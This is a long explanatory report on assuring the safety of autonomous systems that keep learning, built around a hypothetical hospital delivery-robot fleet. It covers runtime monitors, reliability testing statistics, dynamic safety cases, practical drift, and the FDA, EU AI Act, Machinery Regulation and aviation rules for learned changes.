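Zheng and colleagues want the limits to tighten as uncertainty grows. For example, if the robot measures 3 metres to an obstacle but could be wrong by half a metre, it should assume 2.5 metres. With a half-second delay, that lowers its top speed from 2.3 to 2.0 m/s. They would also let foundation models draft new monitors and safety rules, but only if a separate tool or analysis checked them.

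The description in the first step is the weak point. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the machine can hit them even if every later step works correctly. Zheng and colleagues recognise this as one of four main problems. The others are writing vague requirements precisely, combining evidence about separate parts into a conclusion about the whole machine, and keeping that conclusion up to date as the machine changes.

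The proposed agenda starts with small tasks whose results a computer can check, then moves to combinations of components, complete machines, and only later the direct verification of foundation models. The order is sensible, but the agenda contains arguments and no experiments. Much of it depends on requirements such as "select a safe landing site", which people find hard to define even before a model has to follow them.

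### Hazards that the monitor cannot see

A limit helps only if something can measure the approaching danger early enough. The delivery robot's top speed of 2.3 m/s is based on it seeing 3 metres ahead. If people might step out of a doorway 1 metre in front of it, the same calculation gives 0.7 m/s, about half a normal walking pace. The robot has to obey this limit whenever it passes a closed door, even if nobody is behind the door, because it would be too late to slow down only after seeing somebody.

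A monitor cannot check every safety property. Zheng and colleagues note that some depend on hidden physical conditions or future events, and that others take too long to calculate. A monitor may also miss the same dangers as the controller it supervises, just as the runway system's three camera units might all miss the same thing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor for this reason.

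Monitors can also cause harm. The X-15 had a circuit that treated an implausibly fast rotation reading as a sign of a broken gyroscope. About ten seconds into a spin, the aircraft really was rotating that fast, so the circuit disconnected a working gyroscope and, with it, the system that was damping the rotation.

### When stopping does not help

The arguments for Simplex and barrier functions both assume that a safe action always exists. Braking is unsafe for a robot in front of a fire exit because the robot would block the exit, so the safe controller needs a map and enough battery to move clear. For an aircraft rolling along a runway at speed, as in the study by Paul and colleagues, every safe action may depend on the function that has failed.

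Robots can also leave each other with fewer safe actions. If two meet head-on in a narrow corridor, their filters will stop both of them at a safe distance. Neither filter will get them moving again, because a filter only checks the next movement and leaves progress to the ordinary controller. If ten more robots arrive behind them, the corridor may be blocked, with no room for any of them to reverse, even though every robot has kept to its limits.

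*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with part of this problem. According to the paper, most runtime checks look for immediate dangers such as collisions. It adds a check on whether a vehicle that follows a command could still reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. The hospital could use a similar check to stop a robot from entering a corridor unless it had a way out. But congestion depends on all 40 robots at once, so something would have to run the check for the whole fleet.

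Unfair service is harder to limit. Suppose the fleet learns that deliveries to one distant ward take a long time and starts to leave them until last. No delivery breaks a rule, and no robot is in a dangerous place. The hospital could limit each ward's average waiting time, but it would first have to decide what to compare that time with. If three equally busy wards wait 10, 12 and 20 minutes on average, the slowest waits 1.4 times the overall average and twice as long as the fastest. With a limit of 1.5, the slowest ward's wait would be acceptable when compared with the overall average but too long when compared with the fastest ward's. If the slow ward mostly orders routine supplies, the difference may be reasonable.

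Even with an agreed limit, the monitor would detect the problem only after patients had waited, and changing a robot's next movement would not correct it. The hospital could then return to the previous dispatch rules until somebody had investigated the delays. This is probably good enough for a late box of gloves, but urgent medicines need a separate deadline that the fleet must meet even if its average delivery time rises.

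## How does learning affect the evidence that a system is safe?

If the hospital's 40 robots run for a year without hurting anybody, the hospital can use that record to estimate how often they will fail next year, provided their software stayed the same. If the robots learned new routes every week, the hospital instead has 52 one-week records of slightly different fleets, and only the last one describes the robots it will be using tomorrow.

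### How long would a test have to last?

The usual calculation assumes that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, however long it has already run. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt).

As in the tests of the robot swarm, engineers can claim a limit with 95% confidence if any higher rate would have produced a clean test at most 5% of the time, a definition that *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) also gives. They therefore need a test long enough that:

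e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ

Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition is one failure per billion hours, which makes t about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

The same formula shows what the hospital could claim if its robots worked around the clock without a failure:

| Time without a failure or a change | Robot-hours | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures somewhere in the fleet at that rate |
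|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6,720 | One in 2,240 hours | One every 2.3 days |
| One year | 350,000 | One in 117,000 hours | One every 4 months |
| Ten years | 3.5 million | One in 1.17 million hours | One every 3.3 years |

If only evidence from the current version counts, a fleet that changes every week never gets beyond the top row.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Strong evidence from other sources could shorten the test, but an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour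 test must have given the program nearly those odds before the test.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. Extending the trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that common faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

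One option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could not assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is often feasible. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the protection.

### What carries over to the next version?

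*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Similarly, IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Littlewood and Strigini justify such caution on the grounds that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. But Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think the IEC rule is too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much worse. Engineers may also have good reason to expect a new version to be at least as safe, for example if they have only added an independent safety monitor.

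Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors give the old record some weight. They state only a few beliefs that they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic result consistent with them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend that much detail.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so under the 3/λ formula a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe as they are. Assessors who are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles, while those who are 10% confident need 476 million.

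Now suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles and the company updates its software. The number of new miles depends on how confident the assessors are that the update has not made the car less safe:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the original did because the assessors' strong belief, that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, was about the old version. They believe only that the new one is probably no worse. A much longer record for the old version can even increase the number of miles the new version needs, because it might mean that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

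A fleet that learns every week needs a new comparison every week. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed in all n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 52 good weekly updates, that is 53/54, or 98%. This estimate is generous, because a week without incidents does not prove that the update was good. Even if each update independently had a 99% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance of getting through the next 52 without a bad one would be only 59%.

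Assessors can also easily give the old system's record too much credit. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, showed that using beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old software is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 demands or once in two. If we start with the same belief about the new software and it then handles 100 demands without a failure, the worse rate is practically ruled out, and the expected failure probability is about 0.001. But the improvement may have reduced the worse rate from one in two to one in 50. Software that poor would still pass 100 demands 13% of the time, so the expected failure probability is 0.0034, more than three times as high.

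Evidence from earlier operation can count for little when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a purely numerical example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios are less common. Even so, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave changes to the software for later work.

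Failures should also stay on the record after engineers fix the faults that caused them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, calls it more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 hours and the system fails after 500, a fresh test takes about 3,000 further hours. Keeping the record takes about 4,240 further hours, because a test with one failure takes 4.74/λ hours in total, where λ is the maximum failure rate allowed. By this formula, though, a fresh test takes longer if the system runs for more than about 1,750 hours before it fails.

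Safety evidence stays valid longest for parts that do not change, such as a robot's brakes or its runtime monitor. But even this evidence can go out of date, because a safety component's performance depends on the situations the rest of the system creates. A monitor that always stopped robots in time when they kept to the middle of the corridor may sometimes stop them too late once they have learned to turn close to the corners.

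### Practical drift

Evidence that a system is safe can go out of date without any learning, if people gradually change how they use the system. In practical drift, small changes use up a system's safety margins while it still appears to be working safely. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) compares this to driving with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is riskier in general.

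Their worked case is an aircraft that taxis by itself on a wet runway at dusk. A neural network estimates its position from sensor images, and the danger is that it runs off the side. One of five safety barriers disconnects the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. They measure the change in risk as follows:

1. Before the aircraft enters service, the barrier works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Combined with estimates for the other barriers and for events such as obscured runway markings, this gives a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ that the aircraft leaves the runway.
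2. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, operators let them stray further before the barrier acts. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by its original definition.
3. Engineers add these results to the tests, which lowers the barrier's estimated reliability to 30 out of 42, or 71.4%. They also raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%, because the markings must have been obscured each time the barrier was needed.
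4. They recalculate the probability of leaving the runway, which is now 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and divide it by the original figure. The result, called the risk ratio, is 1.49.

The aircraft is still in the "low" risk category, so an assessor who checked only the category would see no change. The operators then allow a greater distance from the centre line and delay the emergency braking. The probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the original figure and above the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway.

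The calculation depends on using the measure's original definition in step 2. If the engineers had rewritten the measure to match the relaxed rule, some of the four failures would not have been counted. Denney and Pai therefore insist that the measure stay the same when the operation changes.

The numbers are illustrative, and ten operations is a small sample. If the barrier still failed a quarter of the time, as in testing, it would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. A ratio of 1.49 is therefore weak evidence of drift by itself. Denney and Pai also suggest following the ratio over time, because a steady rise would be harder to dismiss as chance.

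### Safety cases that change in service

Denney and Pai, with Ibrahim Habli, had proposed in 2015 that engineers connect a safety case to measurements from operation and revise it as the results come in. This is a dynamic safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, now requires something similar. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), manufacturers must use safety performance indicators to keep checking the safety case against data from the fleet. Each indicator connects a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. For the hospital, some of them might be:

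| Claim | Measurement | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Robots do not block fire exits. | Number of robots near each exit, every second | A third robot near any exit |
| Robots stop before they reach a person. | Distance left after each emergency stop | Any distance under 0.5 m |
| Robots rarely depend on the safety filter. | Filter interventions per robot per day | A weekly average above five |
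| Robots use only corridors that the analysts have considered. | Corridors entered each day | Any new corridor |

All of these reviews can take place before anyone is injured. The number of filter interventions is a leading indicator, because it can rise while everybody is still safe. Accident counts are also useful, but they are lagging indicators, which change only after something has gone wrong.

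Companies that test self-driving cars report how often the human driver takes over, and this rate tends to fall as the technology improves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns against treating the rate as a measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and drivers who have come to trust the car may fail to take over when they should. A company could also lower the rate without making the car safer.

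When a measurement crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), they may then correct the assumptions behind the threshold, or they may have to restructure the safety argument. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues describe a framework in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) in which a claim reopens if confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 95%. After a software update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then plan new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, based on the cost of the evidence and the importance of each claim.

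In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) calculate how far confidence in a safety claim should fall. They give every claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They tested the method in a driving simulator on software that detects traffic cones. In earlier tests, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of about 0.96 before they allowed for doubts about the data. During simulated operation, they checked ten video frames at a time and recorded a violation in any frame where the software missed at least half of the nearby cones.

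If two of the ten frames were violations, adding them to the earlier results would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%. Herd and colleagues wanted a stronger response, so their method immediately moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations, whether or not the car hit a cone. Here the evidence is 2/(10 + 2), or one-sixth, so belief would fall by a sixth, from 0.96 to 0.80. Later windows without violations gradually restore it.

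If the hospital measured only exits, stopping distances and filter interventions, it would count the week of the robots' harmless shortcut as clean and become more confident, although the robots had gone somewhere nobody expected. The indicator for new corridors prevents this. The shortcut is direct evidence against the claim that robots use only corridors the analysts have considered, so belief in that claim should move to disbelief. The hospital has tested its claims that robots do not hit people or block exits only in other corridors. The shortcut is not evidence against those claims, but some belief in them should move to uncertainty until somebody inspects the new corridor. If the inspection finds no exits or patients' beds there, confidence can return to its earlier level, but it should not rise just because nothing went wrong.

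These methods have had little testing on real systems. Herd and colleagues used only a simulator. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage of their framework, not the parts that would run during operation or after an update, and demonstrated it on an imaginary nuclear inspection robot. Denney and Pai have a prototype tool that can import data from simulations or sensors. The team that studied self-driving cars had earlier used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast how often drivers would take over, but they do not consider such forecasts suitable for deciding whether a car is safe. For advanced AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a constant flow of operational data could overwhelm the people and tools that maintain a dynamic safety case.

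### Could regular updates hide a decline?

An organisation that revises its safety case whenever the system changes may end up approving whatever the system has become. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to accept a practice that breaks their own safety rules because nothing bad has happened yet. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until those who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. The company judged each change acceptable, but two aircraft crashed.

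Barkett and colleagues write about AI companies, but the same thing could happen to a dynamic safety case. Suppose the robots learn to pass people 2% closer each week. The approved gap of 1.5 metres shrinks to about half a metre in a year. An assessor who compares each week with the last never sees a change of more than 3 centimetres. Comparing each week with the approved gap would show it falling below 1.2 metres in the twelfth week.

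Thresholds therefore deal with much of the objection, as long as they stay fixed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* expects engineers to adjust some thresholds early in commercial service, which is reasonable if the original figure was a poor guess. But an engineer under pressure to keep the robots running could also call a sound threshold a poor guess. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who do not report to managers under pressure to release a product, and outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for money or access. They also want fresh evidence for each new generation of a system, with earlier successes treated as "precedent rather than proof".

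Their cases show how such drift happens but not how often, because they chose disasters that had been thoroughly investigated. Independent review can also fail. At Boeing, company employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers.

An outside reviewer could not check every route that 40 robots learn in a week, but could approve the original thresholds, see every measurement compared with them and decide on any request to loosen one. If the hospital made several such requests in a year, the reviewer should consider their combined effect, because the relaxations in the taxiing example looked acceptable until the second one.

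## Which changes may a system make after approval?

Regulators usually approve a product as it is on a particular day, but a product that keeps learning soon differs from the one they approved. Requiring a new approval for every learned change would keep the hospital's robots switched off for most of the year, while requiring none would let a manufacturer submit a version that behaves cautiously and then allow it to learn to take dangerous risks. American and European authorities have tried several approaches between these extremes, although some of the European rules did not yet apply in early December 2026.

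### A plan for changes to medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, it can instead ask the agency to authorise future changes together with the device, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance on plans for software that uses AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a version from December 2024. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes what a plan should contain:

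1. the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
2. the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
3. an assessment of their effects

A hypothetical program monitors patients' heart rate and blood pressure and alerts a nurse when a patient's condition worsens. The approved version detects 90% of such cases and raises four false alarms a day on a typical ward. The manufacturer plans to retrain it twice a year on data from more hospitals. Under the plan, each new version must still detect at least 90% of cases, and raise no more false alarms than before, in patients whose data was not used to train it.

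| Change | Inside the plan? |
|---|---|
| The new version detects 92% of cases and raises three false alarms a day. | Yes |
| It raises only two false alarms a day but detects 87% of cases. | No, because it fails one of the agreed tests. |
| It can also warn nurses an hour before a patient gets worse, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. | No, because the plan covers detection, not prediction. |
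| It works as before, but the manufacturer wants to sell it for children. | No, because the plan covers adults. |

The early warning is an unintended outcome that most people would welcome. It still falls outside the plan because nurses would use it differently. They might start treating a patient who looks well, and nobody has tested whether that helps. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change outside the plan doesn't always need a new submission, but a new medical use generally does.

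A plan can also fail if the manufacturer tests too many versions. Suppose retraining has not improved the software, but each retrained version has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The manufacturer should therefore choose one version before the final test.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes these plans as particularly useful for devices that manufacturers design to evolve. The FDA approves the range of changes and the way the manufacturer will check them, so it does not need to predict what the software will learn. The method suits software that a company retrains, tests and then releases. It would be harder to apply to robots that change their routes every night, because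 the tests would have to run every night too.

### Learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, also allows for planned learning. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may be able to learn during use. Because the definition says "may", a system without this ability can still fall under the Act. Vision software that the manufacturer froze before delivery and a fleet that learns new routes can both be AI systems.

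The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI safety components in products. The company responsible for such a system, its provider, must show that it meets the requirements before selling it. This is a conformity assessment, and the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and
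- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

An unplanned change is therefore not always substantial. If a system learns to run slightly faster, and this affects neither its compliance nor its purpose, the provider can keep the change without a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is worded more strictly than the definition. It recommends a new assessment after a change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the definition requires that compliance "is affected". If tests showed that a worrying change had not affected compliance, the provider might still need a new assessment under the recital's wording, but not under the definition's. The definition has legal force, while the recital only helps people interpret it.

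*Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, also explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if those changes were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and included in the technical documentation. Under the recital, the provider must also have assessed these changes.

How precisely the provider has to determine them is the hard part. Two descriptions of the robots' learning might both count as plans:

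- "The robots may choose any route that reduces delivery times."
- "The robots may choose any route through corridors A to F, with no more than two robots near an exit and a top speed of 1.5 m/s."

The first would cover nearly everything the fleet might do, including queuing across a fire exit. If it were enough, providers would have an incentive to write vague plans. The recital gives a good reason to reject it, because nobody can assess the effects of "any route" without knowing where the robots might go. The second leaves out the individual routes but gives an assessor something to check. Little practice exists to settle the question, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes the EU as "still deep in the implementation process".

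Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any loops that remain. The European Commission's *Article 15* describes these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

The hospital fleet could easily develop such a loop. Suppose a distant ward needs 100 deliveries a week, but the robots reach it slowly. Each week the nurses stop making a tenth of their remaining requests and carry those items themselves. The fleet plans from recorded requests, so it sends fewer robots, and the waits get longer. After ten weeks the fleet records only about 35 requests a week, although the ward still needs 100 deliveries. Retraining on the latest data would make this worse. The hospital could break the loop by counting the items that nurses carry, or by guaranteeing every ward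 a minimum number of robots.

Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale, which the European Commission's *Recital 155* calls "key" to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. All these duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

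### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

Delivery robots are machines, so a different law matters more for them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Robots that a manufacturer lawfully put on the market under the old directive before that date can still be sold.

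The Regulation has special rules for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy, but it does not define the phrase. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, reports considerable debate about what it means. The narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning after delivery. The wider reading also covers machines whose behaviour came from machine learning, even if the manufacturer has frozen that behaviour. The route-learning fleet fits either reading.

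For these machines, manufacturers have to design the control system so that:

- it does not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space"
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe
- it records data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems, which the manufacturer must make it possible to keep for a year.

The first requirement limits the system's behaviour, as engineers do with monitors and shields. It applies even if leaving the defined space would hurt nobody. A second rule also applies within that space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The Regulation explicitly includes changes made during a learning phase.

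The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, when it sells the machine, arising from "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. It must also cover risks from interactions between machines that work together as "an integral whole". A fleet under one controller probably fits that description, so an assessor could not treat the fleet's risk as 40 times the risk of one robot. Few of the rules discussed so far address emergent behaviour this directly.

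If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as deciding when to brake for a person, an independent body must take part in the assessment. This requirement does not apply to a learned part that only finds faster routes while conventional equipment does the braking. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep learning out of safety functions, as many engineers recommend anyway. But the independent body may then never examine the part of the system most likely to do something unexpected.

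### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The original plan required manufacturers of machinery with an AI safety component to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act.

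The Commission must carry over the part of the AI Act that contains the duty to control feedback loops in systems that learn, and the articles on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It does not have to carry over the exemption for learned changes that the provider determined in advance. Machinery law has its own definition of substantial modification, so the two laws may continue to treat the same learned change differently.

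*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains the case for the change, which is that manufacturers should no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the result will depend on the delegated acts. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

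Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the Omnibus in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe an imaginary forklift truck whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker. The driver stops the truck just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the Omnibus leaves workers without equivalent protection until the Commission acts, and that manufacturers' use of AI Act standards in the meantime is no substitute, because standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

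They make a strong argument that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus names three provisions that let companies combine AI checks with their existing risk and quality management. It also gives the Commission a new power to limit overlapping duties in other sectors. Lawmakers could have used the same method for machinery.

The argument about a two-year gap is weaker. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would not have had to meet them any sooner if it had stayed on the first list. Moving machinery off that list adds a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

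The Machinery Regulation lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on training data, but it does require records of safety decisions in machines with self-evolving behaviour. Ståhl and Romani therefore also go too far in writing that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The records might still not help the forklift driver. The manufacturer might argue that a frozen braking model is not self-evolving, and the Regulation requires the records only so that national authorities can check compliance. It gives a driver or safety representative no right to see them.

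Lawmakers also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which the new machinery requirements will rely on. AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The robots' route-learning software should therefore still count as a safety component if a malfunction could send robots into the path of a moving bed or block an evacuation route, even if the manufacturer describes it as a tool for efficiency.

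### One learned route under the machinery rules

Suppose the hospital buys its 40 robots in February 2027, after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The manufacturer has defined their task as carrying medicines, specimens and supplies, and their movement space as corridors A to F. In June the fleet changes a route. The result depends on where the route goes and what follows from it:

| What the fleet learns | Inside the movement space? | Creates a hazard? | May it continue? |
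|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut through corridor F | Yes | No | Yes |
| A shortcut through an empty service corridor, G | No | No | No |
| A route through corridor C that leaves robots queuing across a fire exit | Yes | Yes | No |
| A quicker turn that requires a shorter safe distance from people | Yes | Yes | No |

The limit applies even to a harmless route like corridor G, which the control system should have prevented the robots from using. The manufacturer could assess the corridor and add it to the movement space. It could also have included G from the start, but then its original risk assessment would have had to cover what the robots might do there.

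The queue can block the fire exit even when every robot in it is somewhere it is allowed to go, so the manufacturer needs the separate rule against learned changes that could lead to hazardous situations, as well as a limit on space. It should have found this hazard in advance, because it intended the fleet to find faster routes and had to consider how the robots would interact.

The queue might also count as a substantial modification of the fleet, which would generally require a new conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, this takes more than a new hazard:

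1. The change happens by physical or digital means after the machine is on the market or in service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the manufacturer had planned for the fleet to learn such routes, the second condition would not be met. Otherwise, the answer might depend on the remedy. Adding a no-stopping zone to the robots' map might not require a new protective device, but installing sensors at the exits and connecting them to the robots' safety controls probably would. The same queue could therefore be a substantial modification in one hospital but not in another, although the people behind the door would be in equal danger. The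 definition also leaves unclear whether modifications include what a machine learns by itself or only changes that people make.

None of this allows the hospital to tolerate the queue. The definition mainly determines when a changed machine needs a new assessment, and the rule against hazardous learned changes applies either way.

The hospital also has to be able to intervene. Where autonomous mobile machinery needs remote supervision, the supervisor must be able to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. Moving it is the useful option at a fire exit, where a stopped robot could block the way out. The machinery must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. One person may supervise several robots, but needs an accurate view of where they all are, which becomes harder if 40 robots need attention at once.

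### Aviation and models that stay fixed

Aviation authorities make a sharper distinction. In a 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA separated "learned AI", which stays fixed in use, from "learning AI", which continues to change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between offline and online learning in much the same way. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained offline and excludes those that learn in operation.

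Both authorities can consider a fixed model if the manufacturer supplies enough evidence for its role in the aircraft. Neither yet has a general way to approve a model that changes itself in service. The draft industry standard and the study of the runway system discussed earlier also cover only models that finish learning before they enter service.

An airline can still collect data for training a better model. For example, cameras on its aircraft might record unusual runway markings, and the manufacturer might use the images to retrain its network on the ground. The new network is a change to the aircraft's design, so the manufacturer needs approval before anybody flies with it. American and European rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major and need closer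 examination, even if the manufacturer planned them in advance.

If each aircraft instead retrained its network on board every night, a fleet of 300 would produce 109,500 versions in a year. Two pilots could fly the same type of aircraft on the same day and find that it corrected their steering differently. After an incident, investigators would also have to preserve the version involved before it changed again. Approving one version at a time avoids these problems, but an aircraft may keep a known weakness for months while the manufacturer tests and certifies a correction.

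European aviation rules may eventually have to address systems that learn in service. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain rules on AI safety components in aviation. Those requirements include the duty to control feedback loops. But this does not oblige EASA to approve a system that learns in flight.

### Who is liable for what a product learns?

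Approval does not settle who pays if somebody is hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products, expressly including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

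A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess this, they must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it. Learning is not in itself a defect, but according to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If a robot learned to take shortcuts and knocked over a patient, the manufacturer could not escape liability merely by showing that the robot had behaved well on the day of delivery.

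Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by arguing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and its introduction mentions machine-learning algorithms as an example. A court might therefore have to decide who controlled the learning. The manufacturer's position would be weaker if its own servers had trained the fleet than if the hospital had modified the software without permission.

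Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury and loss of private property. The hospital could not recover the cost of a crushed supply trolley, and nobody could claim for the harmless shortcut, however surprising it was.

### The same route under different tests

The FDA's plans and the aviation rules do not cover delivery robots, but applying each approach to the same two routes shows how much their tests differ. One route is the harmless shortcut through corridor G. The other stays in approved corridors but leaves robots queuing across a fire exit, although no fire occurs that day.

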